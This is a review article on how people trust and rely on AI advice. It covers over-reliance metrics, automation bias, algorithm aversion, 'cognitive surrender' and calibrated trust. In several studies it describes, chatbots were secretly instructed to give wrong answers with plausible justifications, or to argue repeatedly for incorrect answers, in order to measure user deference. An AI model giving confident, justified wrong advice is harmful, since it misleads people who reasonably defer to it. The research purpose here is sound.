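# Over-trust in AI advice: how trust follows performance, and why efficient systems can spread wrong advice

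## Trust, reliance and how over-reliance is measured

Over-reliance on AI advice means accepting it when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Psychologists studied both errors among people who advise one another, and engineers studied them among operators of automated equipment, decades before today's chatbots. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, cite usage research from 2025 that put the weekly users of OpenAI's ChatGPT above 700 million, with most messages asking for information or practical guidance. Researchers want to know when people take AI advice, how closely their willingness to take it follows the system's accuracy, and whether they would take the same wrong advice from a person.

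Suppose a man thinks he should throw out cooked rice that was left on the stove overnight. He asks a chatbot and gets the reply that thorough reheating will make the rice safe. The reply is wrong, because bacteria that grow in cooked rice can leave a toxin that survives heating. If he eats the rice, he over-relies on the chatbot. If he had instead thought the rice was safe and eaten it despite the chatbot's correct advice to throw it out, he would have under-relied on it.

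Trust is the belief that an adviser will help when the outcome is uncertain, and the example so far hasn't involved it. Reliance is behaviour, in this case what the man does with the rice. He may eat it because he is hungry and late, even if he thinks chatbots are hopeless on food safety, or throw it away because a guest has a weak stomach, even if he thinks they are excellent. Automation bias (following an automated aid and overlooking evidence against it) is a tendency towards over-reliance. Algorithm aversion (rejecting an algorithm's advice when one would accept the same advice from a person) is a tendency towards under-reliance, but neither term specifies how to count the errors.

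### First answer, advice, final answer

The standard experiment has the same structure as the rice case. Researchers call it the judge-advisor system, with the participant as the judge and the AI as the advisor. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, credits it to a 1995 paper by Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) reports a typical version, in which lay people answered school science questions and doctors made diagnoses. For each of 30 problems, participants first chose an answer alone. They then saw the AI's answer with a confidence percentage, and either kept their own answer or switched. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the correct answer and asked participants to rate their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

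The first answer lets researchers distinguish a person whom the AI persuaded from a person who would have said the same thing anyway. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review collected a first answer. Asking for one makes the design somewhat different from ordinary use, since people mostly consult chatbots about things they do not already know, as Jones and colleagues point out. Researchers can learn little from the design about people who have no answer of their own, because those people have nothing to switch from.

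When the answer is a number, researchers measure how far the person moves:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a person guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, the adviser says 160, and the person settles on 145. The two estimates were 60 apart and the person moved 45 towards the advice, so the weight is 45/60, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. The weight is undefined if the adviser's number equals the first estimate, and it exceeds 1 if the person moves past the adviser's number.

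More seriously, the formula does not include the true value. If the jar holds 150 sweets, a weight of 0.75 cuts the error from 50 to 5. If it holds 110, the same weight raises the error from 10 to 35. So a high weight is not a fault in itself. When two unbiased estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best weight is 0.5. Averages across people can also mislead, because the average is 0.5 both when everyone moves halfway to the advice and when half the group ignores it and half adopts it outright.

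### Counting errors in yes-or-no questions

Researchers can count mistakes directly when each question has only two possible answers. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 such questions. The AI is right on 80, so the person's first answer is right on the other 20. The person accepts 60 of the AI's 80 right answers and 12 of its 20 wrong ones.

The person then accepts 75% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice, a difference of only 15 percentage points. Under-reliance is 25% (20 of 80), and over-reliance is 60% (12 of 20). Someone who accepted everything, or tossed a coin each time, would show no difference between right and wrong advice.

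In total the person accepts 72 of the 100 pieces of advice and finishes with 68 correct answers. Eight of the 22 experiments in the review report this kind of acceptance rate, often called the "switch fraction", but we can learn very little from it alone. Someone who judged the advice better could also accept 72 pieces, all of them right, and finish with 92 correct answers. A gullible person could reach the same 72 by accepting all 20 wrong pieces and 52 right ones, and finish with only 52 correct answers.

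Overall agreement with the AI is even less informative, because it also counts the questions on which the person and the AI never differed. With 200 such questions added, the person ends on the AI's answer in 272 of 300 cases, or 91%. At that rate the two appear to cooperate smoothly, and the 12 harmful switches make up only 4% of the total.

For this reason many researchers count only disagreements. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a scheme, proposed by Max Schemmer and colleagues in 2023, that classifies cases by whether a person's first answer was right and whether the person kept it. It adds that reliance "cannot be inferred" when the first answer already matches the advice. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) defines Schemmer's two summary measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people accept the advice when their first answer was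 wrong and the AI was right (60 of 80 cases, or 75%). Relative self-reliance is how often they reject the advice when their first answer was right and the AI was wrong (8 of 20, or 40%).

Other studies divide by something else, and the results can differ enormously. Suppose that on 30 of the 200 agreed questions the person and the AI were both wrong. Three published ways of counting over-reliance then give these figures for the same behaviour:

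| What the study counts | Calculation | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted, out of all wrong advice in disagreements (Srinivasan and Thomason) | 12 / 20 | 60% |
| Wrong advice accepted, out of all disagreements (formula in Raees and Papangelis) | 12 / 100 | 12% |
| Final answers matching wrong advice, out of all wrong advice, shared mistakes included (the "traditional view" in Raees and Papangelis) | 42 / 50 | 84% |

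The 84% figure counts 30 mistakes as effects of the AI's influence, even though the person had already made them alone. The 12% figure has a different defect because it falls whenever the AI improves. If the AI were right in 95 of the 100 disagreements and the person accepted all five wrong answers, the formula would give 5%, although the person had caught none of the AI's errors. Ten of the 22 experiments in the review take the traditional view, ten follow Schemmer, and two use a scheme by Federico Cabitza and colleagues that scores whether the AI's influence left the decision better or worse. Two studies' over-reliance rates may therefore differ only because they were calculated differently.

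When a question has more than two options, a person and an AI can disagree and both be wrong. This could happen in *Adjust for Trust*, where doctors chose among four diagnoses. Such cases are included in that paper's over-reliance rate but not in relative self-reliance, which requires the person's first answer to be right.

### What real acceptance rates look like

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfake videos. The AI gave only a verdict or a probability, without conversation. People and AI disagreed in about a third of cases. In those cases, people accepted the AI's advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong.

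The gap is 14 points, almost exactly the gap in the worked example, although everything else looks different: under-reliance is 66% and over-reliance only 20%. To pull the two things apart, Berger and colleagues borrow signal detection theory, a method for separating how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Write H for the acceptance rate of right advice and F for that of wrong advice, and let z convert a rate into its position on a standard normal curve. Then

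d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means better discrimination between right and wrong advice. A negative c means a general readiness to accept advice, and a positive c means a general reluctance. The imaginary person in the worked example has a d′ of 0.42 and a c of −0.46, while the pooled rates from the ten datasets give a d′ of 0.43 and a c of +0.63. The imaginary person and the average real person are therefore almost equally poor at telling good advice from bad, and differ mainly in how willing they are to accept it. A study that reported only over-reliance would make the imaginary person look three times as gullible as the average real person.

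The choice of questions moves the rates as well. Jones and colleagues had participants talk with an AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer in four conversations running, and in two of their experiments some participants never learned the correct answers. When the fifth conversation concerned the question on which a participant felt least sure, 89% accepted the adviser's answer. When it concerned the question on which the participant was most confidently right, 48% did. (The adviser's fifth answer was right for about half the participants in the low-confidence experiment and always wrong in the other, so only the 48% is a pure over-reliance rate.)

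Part of that difference is noise, because people who are unsure sometimes change their answer for no reason. The researchers allow for this with a baseline of (1 − c)/2, where c here is the person's first confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The chance of switching at random is therefore 50% for someone with no confidence and zero for someone who is certain. Average confidence was 23% on the uncertain questions and 95% on the confident ones, which puts the baselines near 39% and 3%. Above chance, the adviser's effect is about 50 points on the uncertain questions and 45 on the confident ones, a much smaller gap than the one between the raw figures of 89% and 48%.

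### Why trust questionnaires are a poor substitute

Asking people how far they trust an adviser is much easier than staging disagreements, but the answers can be misleading. Buçinca and colleagues (2020) gave the classic demonstration in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. They showed 65 people pictures of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, recommended an answer and explained it either by showing four similar plates or by listing the ingredients it had recognised. Each participant saw both kinds of explanation.

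Participants trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients (3.68 on a five-point scale) than when it showed similar plates (3.44), and 65% picked the ingredient version as the more trustworthy. Overall accuracy did not differ, but when the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 48% of the time with the ingredient list and 63% with the similar plates. Because there were only two possible answers, they gave the AI's wrong answer in the other 52% and 37% of cases. They did not answer before seeing the AI's advice, so these figures don't separate mistakes caused by the AI from mistakes people would have made unaided. The two explanations can still be compared because the same people saw both.

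Which explanation people trusted more also depended on their task. A different group, who only had to predict the AI's decision rather than judge the meal themselves, trusted the version with similar plates more (3.55 against 3.40).

Raees and Papangelis give the current explanation of why measures of trust and reliance diverge. Trust is a broad impression of a system, while reliance happens case by case. A person may think highly of an AI because it tends to agree with them, without ever having tested it on a question where they disagree. Another may distrust an AI but use it because they have nothing better. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, a 2026 study based on interviews and think-aloud sessions, for example, complained that AI invented facts and was weak at mathematics, but still relied on it heavily.

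Experiments with larger samples find similar gaps. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants learned the right answer after every conversation. Those with the consistently wrong adviser rated their likelihood of following it in real life at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them had just followed it on the last question. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity, either after discussing it with an AI or another person, or without any discussion. Participants rated the AI far more trustworthy than the human adviser, by 0.92 standard deviations, yet average donations were statistically indistinguishable: £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none. That result is weaker evidence than it appears, because AI and human advisers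 who named a sum recommended nearly the same one, about £36. A donation also has no correct amount. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes this point about personal and moral advice generally, so researchers can record whether people follow such advice but often cannot say whether they over-rely on it.

Correlations between trust and reliance are mostly modest, and they depend on how one groups the data. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, people who trusted the AI more also followed it more (r = 0.425, or about 18% of the variation). Within each explanation condition, however, the correlation was negative. This can happen when conditions that raise average trust also raise average reliance, even though the more trusting people within each condition follow the AI less. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several dimensions of trust and found that only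 trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance. Its coefficient was 0.209, less than half that of the person's opinion before the conversation (0.479).

There is also good evidence that trust ratings can predict reliance. Srinivasan and Thomason compared the trust rating each participant gave after one problem with what that participant did the next time they disagreed with the AI. Across trust levels, the correlation with acceptance ranged from about 0.80 to 0.95. Doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The correlations use the average for each trust level, which hides individual variation, so they overstate how well one rating predicts one decision. Even so, a rating given during a task clearly carries information that a single questionnaire at the end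 may miss.

A trust rating doesn't measure whether the advice is correct. The doctors' figures are consistent with trust making them more willing to accept advice in general, both good and bad. Someone who rates their trust at 8 out of 10 on a questionnaire may be relying on correct or incorrect advice.

### Calibrated trust

Because neither high nor low trust is right in itself, researchers need a standard for how much is appropriate. Many studies judge in hindsight that a person should have accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that people don't know the right answer when they decide. They define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own, and they call it appropriate when it matches what a rational person with the same information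 would choose. On this account, a person with calibrated trust accepts advice when the adviser is more likely than they are to be right on the question at hand.

In the worked example, the person rejected 28 pieces of advice, yet 20 of those (71%) were right. Unless the person had a better clue and didn't use it, the sensible policy was to accept all the advice, which would have produced 80 correct answers instead of 68. Scored by hindsight, this person over-relies on the AI by accepting 60% of its wrong advice. But by the definition of Guo and colleagues, the same person relies on it too little, accepting 72% of all advice when a rational chooser would accept 100%.

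The choice of definition changes the diagnosis. Guo and colleagues note that experiments regularly find people with AI help doing better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests too little reliance. By the hindsight score, however, much of the lost accuracy comes from wrong advice that people accepted. They therefore split the loss in two. If the questions contained enough clues to sort good advice from bad perfectly, 100 correct answers would be possible, and someone who accepts 72 pieces of advice could reach 92 at best. The 8 answers between 100 and 92 are lost because the person accepts too few pieces of advice, and the 24 between 92 and the actual 68 are lost because they accept the wrong ones. Telling this person to trust the AI more, or less, would not reduce the larger loss.

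The rule of accepting advice whenever the adviser is more likely to be right also assumes that both mistakes are equally bad. Guo and colleagues therefore measure errors by the harm they do rather than by their number. For the man with the rice, throwing out safe rice wastes one pot, while food poisoning might be fifty times worse. He should then eat only if the chance that the chatbot is right exceeds 50/51, or about 98%. A chatbot that was right about leftovers nine times in ten would not be reliable enough, so he would be sensible to throw the rice away even on days when the advice to eat it was correct.

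## Three views of how people treat AI advice

Researchers disagree about how people usually miss this standard. Some think people defer to automated advice too readily, and others think people reject advice they should take. A third group thinks people mostly respond sensibly to what they know about the adviser, and that counting the errors people accept cannot prove otherwise. Experiments support each position, but the tasks that participants did were very different.

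### People defer too readily

The worry that people defer too much to machines predates chatbots. As computerised monitors spread through cockpits, nuclear power plants and intensive care units, psychologists noticed that operators sometimes stopped checking the monitors' output. By 1996, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka were calling this automation bias.

An operator who obeys a false instruction makes an error of commission, and one who misses a fault because no alarm sounded makes an error of omission. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so, although they insisted in an interview that they would only have reduced its power to idle. A 2005 simulation found omission errors among experienced air-traffic controllers using a device that warned of possible conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When the device failed near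 the end, considerably fewer controllers noticed the conflict than when they did the job by hand. The rates of both errors vary a lot between studies. One aviation study found an omission rate of 55% and no commission errors, while two others found commission errors more common.

Psychologists usually give three reasons for automation bias. People prefer to think as little as a task allows, they assume that an automated aid is better at analysis than they are, and they work less hard when they share a task, whether with a machine or a colleague. Only the second reason concerns trust. People trying to save effort could accept wrong advice even from an aid they thought mediocre.

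Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, extend the worry to language models, which they say differ from earlier technologies in their collaborative role. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, tested this worry with a game played for money, using a design that Schreck, Klingbeil and Grützner (2023) had described in *Overtrust in Algorithms*. One player either keeps a sum of money or passes all of it to a partner, and the researchers triple any money passed. The partner then keeps everything or returns half. In one round, the first player also gets advice based on the partner's past decisions and said to come from an expert or from an AI.

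With a stake of €10, for example, passing on the money leaves each player with €15 if the partner is fair, and leaves the first player with nothing if not. Someone who cares only about money should pass it on when the chance of a fair partner is above two in three. Bad advice can hurt both players. If the first player follows the AI's advice to keep the money when the partner would have been fair, the first player ends up €5 worse off and the partner €15 worse off.

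Klingbeil and colleagues found that people followed the AI's advice even when it contradicted both the available information and their own assessment, which often left them and others worse off. "Over-reliance" has an unusual meaning here. Nobody can know beforehand what the partner will do, so Schreck and colleagues proposed to treat following counterintuitive advice as a sign of overtrust, whether or not the advice turned out to be wrong. They planned to identify counterintuitive advice by asking participants and observing a control group that played without advice. Participants saw the advice only once, so they had no experience to suggest that it was better than their own judgement.

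According to *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers*, a bachelor's thesis (Voorter, 2026), people in the original experiment followed ChatGPT more often than a human adviser, even an expert one. In Voorter's follow-up, which used a simplified version of the experiment's game, people followed both about equally. But the follow-up had 71 participants, nearly all aged 18 to 24, and the thesis's own calculation had called for at least 104, so the result does little to undermine the original finding.

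### Cognitive surrender

Many psychologists divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, add AI as a "System 3" outside the brain. They distinguish cognitive surrender, which is adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, from offloading, where a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the result, as with a calculator.

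Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 participants worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each time with a short justification. Those with access to the chatbot chose how much to use it.

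People with access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right, while those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. Access also raised average confidence from 65.3 to 77.0 out of 100, and people who received more faulty answers were not significantly less confident. Shaw called people's readiness to surrender "pretty shocking" in comments to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where both researchers work.

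The figure of 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give unaided, and the researchers did not collect participants' answers before they could consult it. Faulty advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all questions, but participants consulted the chatbot on only 52.8% of them. If faulty advice had no effect on the other questions, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points where people did consult the chatbot, from roughly 46% to 19%. By this rough estimate, they lost 59% of the correct answers they would have given alone. The true figure may be a little higher, because people who enjoy effortful thinking used the chatbot less, so those who consulted it may have been weaker at the puzzles. Even 59% is about three times the 20% acceptance of wrong advice in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues combined.

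In another experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave tried to make participants more careful. Half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. This group rejected 42.3% of the faulty AI answers they saw, against 20.0% in the control group, though they still followed more than half. They also accepted slightly more of the accurate answers (92.2% against 87.6%). Overall, they were much better than the control group at telling accurate answers from faulty ones (d′ of 1.22 against 0.31), and only slightly more reluctant to accept answers in general (c of −0.81 against −1.00).

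### People reject advice they should take

Another line of research began with the opposite complaint, that people trust statistical formulas too little. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared experts' predictions of outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations with those of simple formulas, and found that the formulas did better. A later analysis of 136 studies of health and behaviour found that formulas did 10% better on average. Experts were not persuaded, and many organisations kept using human judgement.

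In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) suspected that people start to avoid an algorithm when they see it make a mistake. Their example is a driver who picks a slow route to work. He soon forgives his own error, but he might stop using a GPS that made the same one.

They tested the idea in five experiments with 2,367 people. In the first, participants used information from former business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. One group first saw how well the model did on 15 students, another saw how well their own forecasts did, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. All participants then made a single choice for ten more students: whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

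Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's in the three experiments with business students, and 90–97% more in two others, where people ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers. Yet in all four experiments that varied whether people saw the model perform, those who had seen it were less likely to bet on it. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts, 610 saw the model do better, so the reluctance can't be explained by people happening to see the model do badly. Even those 610 chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in one of the four experiments that difference could have been chance. In the first experiment, people would have earned $1.78 on average by betting on the model and $1.38 by betting on themselves.

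Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable, because the researchers had described it as sophisticated and participants then saw it miss by about 23 percentile points on average. In the first experiment, confidence in the model was above 3 on a five-point scale among people who had not seen it perform and around 2.5 among those who had. Confidence in the human forecasts hardly changed, which is harder to defend because they missed by about 27 points. The two ratings ended up roughly level, and most people who were equally confident in both bet on the human. Vanity was not the only reason, because in the last experiment the human forecaster was another participant, and seeing the model perform still made people less willing to bet on it.

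The pattern also appears at work, where more is at stake than a small bonus. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, describes managers who failed to hand hiring decisions to a more efficient algorithm because they overestimated their own recruiting skill. When AI helped screen teachers in Ghana, full automation outperformed AI and human evaluators together, because the evaluators ignored the AI's recommendations and graded in their own way.

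Rejecting advice does more harm the more accurate the adviser is compared with the person. Suppose a diagnostic system is right on 80 of 100 hard cases, a physician working alone is right on 40, and their errors are independent. If the physician accepts 34% of the system's right advice and 20% of its wrong advice, as people did on average in the data of Berger and colleagues, the physician will get about 55 cases right. Accepting all the advice would get 80 right. Physicians may well accept more advice than that, but the habit of rejecting advice, which cost Dietvorst's participants 40 cents, could leave a patient with a wrong diagnosis.

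### People adjust sensibly

Both complaints assume that someone who accepted wrong advice, or rejected right advice, should have known better. Often they couldn't have. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a person is right with probability p, the adviser is right with probability q, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and

probability that the adviser is right = q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

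When the person and the AI disagree, the probability that the advice is right exceeds one half whenever q is greater than p. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.9, it is 0.36/0.42, or 86%. A person with no other information should then accept the advice in every disagreement, even though this makes the over-reliance rate 100%. Someone who sometimes rejected the advice to show independence would lose about six right answers for every wrong one avoided.

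Irlenbusch also warns against judging whether people's trust in AI is well calibrated only by whether they accept its advice. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), a paper on lie detection, criticizes computing research for treating over-reliance as excessive trust without comparing it with the best possible use of the AI.

Rejecting advice can also be sensible. Irlenbusch cites a 2022 study by Allen and Choudhury in which experienced workers were more averse to an algorithm because they felt accountable for the consequences of inaccurate advice. A worker who takes the blame for the algorithm's errors and gets little credit for its successes may benefit from rejecting some good advice, even if this is bad for the employer.

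Cognitive surrender looks different by this standard. Shaw and Nave themselves accept that it is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy. Their participants also had no reason to suspect that hidden instructions were making a familiar chatbot give wrong answers. And although it was wrong about half the time, most groups did better with it than without it:

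| Experiment and condition | Correct without the chatbot | Correct with the chatbot available |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | about 51% |
| Second experiment, no time limit | 46.9% | 51.9% |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds per question | 32.6% | 38.9% |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% |

(The figure of 51% is the average of the scores with accurate and faulty advice. In the second and third experiments, the score without the chatbot comes from a single question per person, so small differences mean little.)

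The puzzles were so hard that a chatbot no better than a coin toss was about as accurate as most participants, so following it blindly would have barely lowered their accuracy. The exception is the group in the last row, who had a bonus and feedback. They were right 64% of the time alone, so the chatbot was less accurate than they were. They should have followed its advice only when they could see that it was correct, but they followed so much faulty advice that, on average, the chatbot did not help them.

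In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by about five points and confidence by nearly twelve. The rise in confidence is harder to justify, because someone who defers for good reasons should still remember that the adviser may be wrong.

### How appreciation and aversion can both be real

If people judge advisers by what they know of them, they should sometimes prefer an algorithm to a person. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that they do. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, saw advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the person's actual weight. This was the average guess of 415 earlier participants, so the researchers could truthfully describe it either as an average of people's estimates or as the output of an algorithm based on those estimates. Participants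 gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people.

The preference also appeared when people predicted how popular songs would be and how attractive one person would find another. The researchers expected romance to be a difficult case because it was the most subjective task they could think of. When they asked other researchers to predict the result of the romance experiment, those researchers predicted algorithm aversion.

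People can show appreciation in this sense and still take too little advice. When two estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weight on advice is the variance of one's own error divided by the sum of both variances. An average of 415 independent guesses has 1/415 of the variance of a single guess, so its best weight would be 415/416, or almost 1. Guessers tend to share some errors, which lowers the best weight, and participants did not know how many guesses had been averaged. Still, a weight of 0.45 was far too low for advice this good. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would have moved to 152 after advice from the algorithm and to 149 after advice from people, when the correct answer was 164.

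Logg's and Dietvorst's results are compatible because people can prefer an algorithm's advice to another person's and still prefer their own judgement to both. Logg and colleagues compared an algorithm with another adviser, while Dietvorst and colleagues mostly compared it with the participant's own judgement. In earlier research that Logg and colleagues cite, people typically moved only 30–35% of the way towards anyone's advice. Logg and colleagues also found in their own experiments that the preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate.

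Experience also matters, since Dietvorst's participants became averse to the model after seeing it make mistakes. His control groups had seen no mistakes, and they chose the model more often than the human. Participants in the weight experiment never saw the algorithm err either. Logg and colleagues complain that later writers cite *Algorithm Aversion* as proof of a general distrust of algorithms, which Dietvorst and colleagues never claimed to show.

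This reconciliation is probably right, but seeing a computer make mistakes does not always put people off. Logg and colleagues mention a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which people still preferred a computer's arguments about logic problems after seeing it err. Irlenbusch cites forecasting experiments by Filiz and colleagues in which people became less averse to an algorithm as feedback showed them how its forecasts compared with their own. The effect of seeing errors seems to depend on what else people learn at the same time.

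### Where the views disagree

The idea that people adjust sensibly also has a weakness, because almost any behaviour is rational given suitable beliefs. People can rationally accept all of an AI's advice if they think it is nearly perfect, or reject all of it if they think it is useless. The idea is worth testing only if it rules something out, which it does on four questions.

**Does reliance follow accuracy?** If people adjust sensibly, their reliance should fall when an adviser gets worse and recover when it improves, by roughly the amount the evidence warrants. Dietvorst's participants dropped a better forecaster after seeing its errors, while Shaw and Nave's kept following most of the faulty answers they saw, even with feedback after every question. This may be partly because Dietvorst's participants chose a forecaster before seeing any of its forecasts for the students in question,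 whereas Shaw and Nave's saw a specific answer with a plausible justification. It is easier to distrust an adviser in general than to say what is wrong with a particular argument. Jones and colleagues tested more directly whether reliance follows accuracy, using an adviser that was wrong in four conversations in a row.

**Do people believe an AI more than a person?** A sensible person would use the source only as a clue to accuracy, so whether advice is labeled as AI or human should matter less once people know each adviser's track record. Automation bias predicts that people will still favor advice labeled as AI, while algorithm aversion predicts that they will discount it. The weight experiment can't distinguish these views because its advice was nearly perfect, so participants who gave more weight to the algorithm were closer to the truth. Researchers need to give people the same wrong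 advice under both labels.

**Does efficiency lower scrutiny?** Two of the usual explanations of automation bias are about saving effort, so they predict that people will check less when advice is quick and easy to use. But checking less can be reasonable. If a check takes ten minutes and finds a mistake one time in fifty, it's worth doing for a drug dose but hardly for a film recommendation. People seem to make this trade-off. *Worse Than Human?* (2022), a law review article on when people want an algorithm to decide for them, found that their preferences depended more on the relative costs and benefits of the two decision-makers than on their relative accuracy.

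Experiments with time pressure provide a first, indirect test. Shaw and Nave expected a limit of 30 seconds per question to make people rely more on the chatbot, but people consulted it slightly less often (on 49.9% of questions, against 53.9% without the limit) and followed its faulty answers about as often (72.3% against 74.6%). The limit made them worse at finding the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. Across the three experiments, time pressure cut the share of faulty answers that people successfully corrected by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2%, and raised the share they replaced with another wrong answer by about 8 points, to 13.8%. These results concern hurried users, however, and a fast or fluent adviser might have a different effect.

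**Do expertise and high stakes protect people?** The pilots who shut down a healthy engine were trained professionals, which suggests that experience alone does not protect people. Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals who make forecasts in their work relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Shaw and Nave found that people who scored higher on a short reasoning test followed fewer faulty answers and got more of those questions right. An expert who rejects half of all advice indiscriminately will avoid half of the wrong advice but also lose half of the right advice. Expertise protects people only if it raises d′, their ability to tell right advice from wrong. A higher c alone would make them reject more of both, so they would follow less wrong advice but miss more right advice.

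## Does trust follow the adviser's accuracy?

A person can learn how accurate an adviser is from a stated figure, from the outcomes of earlier advice, or from the advice itself. The man with the rice might have read that the chatbot is right about food safety 90% of the time. He might remember that its last suggestion made him ill. Or he might know that heat does not destroy the toxin, and so reject the advice. None of these is fully reliable. The 90% may have been measured on easier questions than his, and outcomes can arrive late or not at all. Someone who knows enough about toxins to judge the answer also has little need for the advice.

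### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, compared how a model's stated accuracy and its observed accuracy affect people's trust in it. They recruited 1,994 people online to read descriptions of 40 real speed dates and predict whether one of the two people would want to see the other again. Participants then saw a model's prediction and could change their own. Some were told nothing about the model's accuracy, while others were told that it had been right in 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases. All four figures were true, because the researchers had built four models of different quality and used 40 dates on which all of them made the same predictions. After 20 dates, participants saw their own accuracy so far and the model's. The model's accuracy was 80% for everyone.

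Before they saw that screen, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate accepted its predictions more often than people who had read a figure of 60% or 70%, or no figure. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in acceptance rates before the screen and 1.4% after it. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct prediction made no detectable difference.

That drop looks too large for a record of 20 dates. A model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer out of 20 right about 13% of the time, so a score of 80% is weak evidence against the stated figure. The researchers had tested their models on 500 dates. Adding the 20 new ones gives (450 + 16)/520, or 89.6%, for the 90% model, and (300 + 16)/520, or 60.8%, for the 60% model. Someone who knew the size of the test and thought the new dates were like the old ones should still have expected the models' accuracy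 to differ by nearly 30 points. But participants knew only that the test had been large, and a model can do worse in use than in its makers' tests. Yin and colleagues worry that people may wrongly lose trust in an accurate model after a few early errors.

The screen also told people how accurate they were themselves, which may matter more. Agreement with the model rose afterwards in every group, even among people who had read that it was 95% accurate and then learned that it was right only 80% of the time. If they had been comparing its performance with the stated figure, they should have trusted it less. Yin and colleagues think they compared it with their own performance, since only 68 of the 1,994 had done as well as the model. The best evidence comes from 146 people who had read that the model was 60% accurate and whose own scores fell between that figure and the 80% it achieved. After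 learning that it had done better than they had, they accepted more of its advice, by 15 points without a bonus and 11 with one. This is a sensible response to a more accurate adviser. But everyone in the experiment saw the screen, so people might have accepted more advice in the second half anyway, for instance because they were tired.

A second experiment, with 757 people, tested more extreme records. When the model had been right on all of the first 20 dates, people who had read that its accuracy was 90% still accepted more of its advice than people who had read 60%. When it had been right on only 55% of them, the stated accuracy made no detectable difference. People were right to disregard the figure in that case, because a model with a true accuracy of 90% would do that badly only about six times in 100,000.

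In the third experiment, 1,042 people saw the model get 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 dates right, and then all saw the same predictions for the last 20. Those who had seen a better record accepted more of these predictions, whether the accuracy they had read at the start was 50% or 90%. Since the predictions were the same, the record must have made the difference.

### Immediate feedback on a simple aid

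People learn more when they see the outcome of every decision. Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues, in *Do I Trust My Machine Teammate?* (2019), had 30 people act as inspectors in a drinking-glass factory. They could not see the glass and had only a system's warning light, which was supposed to come on when the glass was faulty. They chose to pass or examine the glass and then saw its actual condition. After each round, they rated their trust in the system and estimated its accuracy. Everyone worked 30 rounds with each of seven systems, whose accuracy ranged from 30% to 90%.

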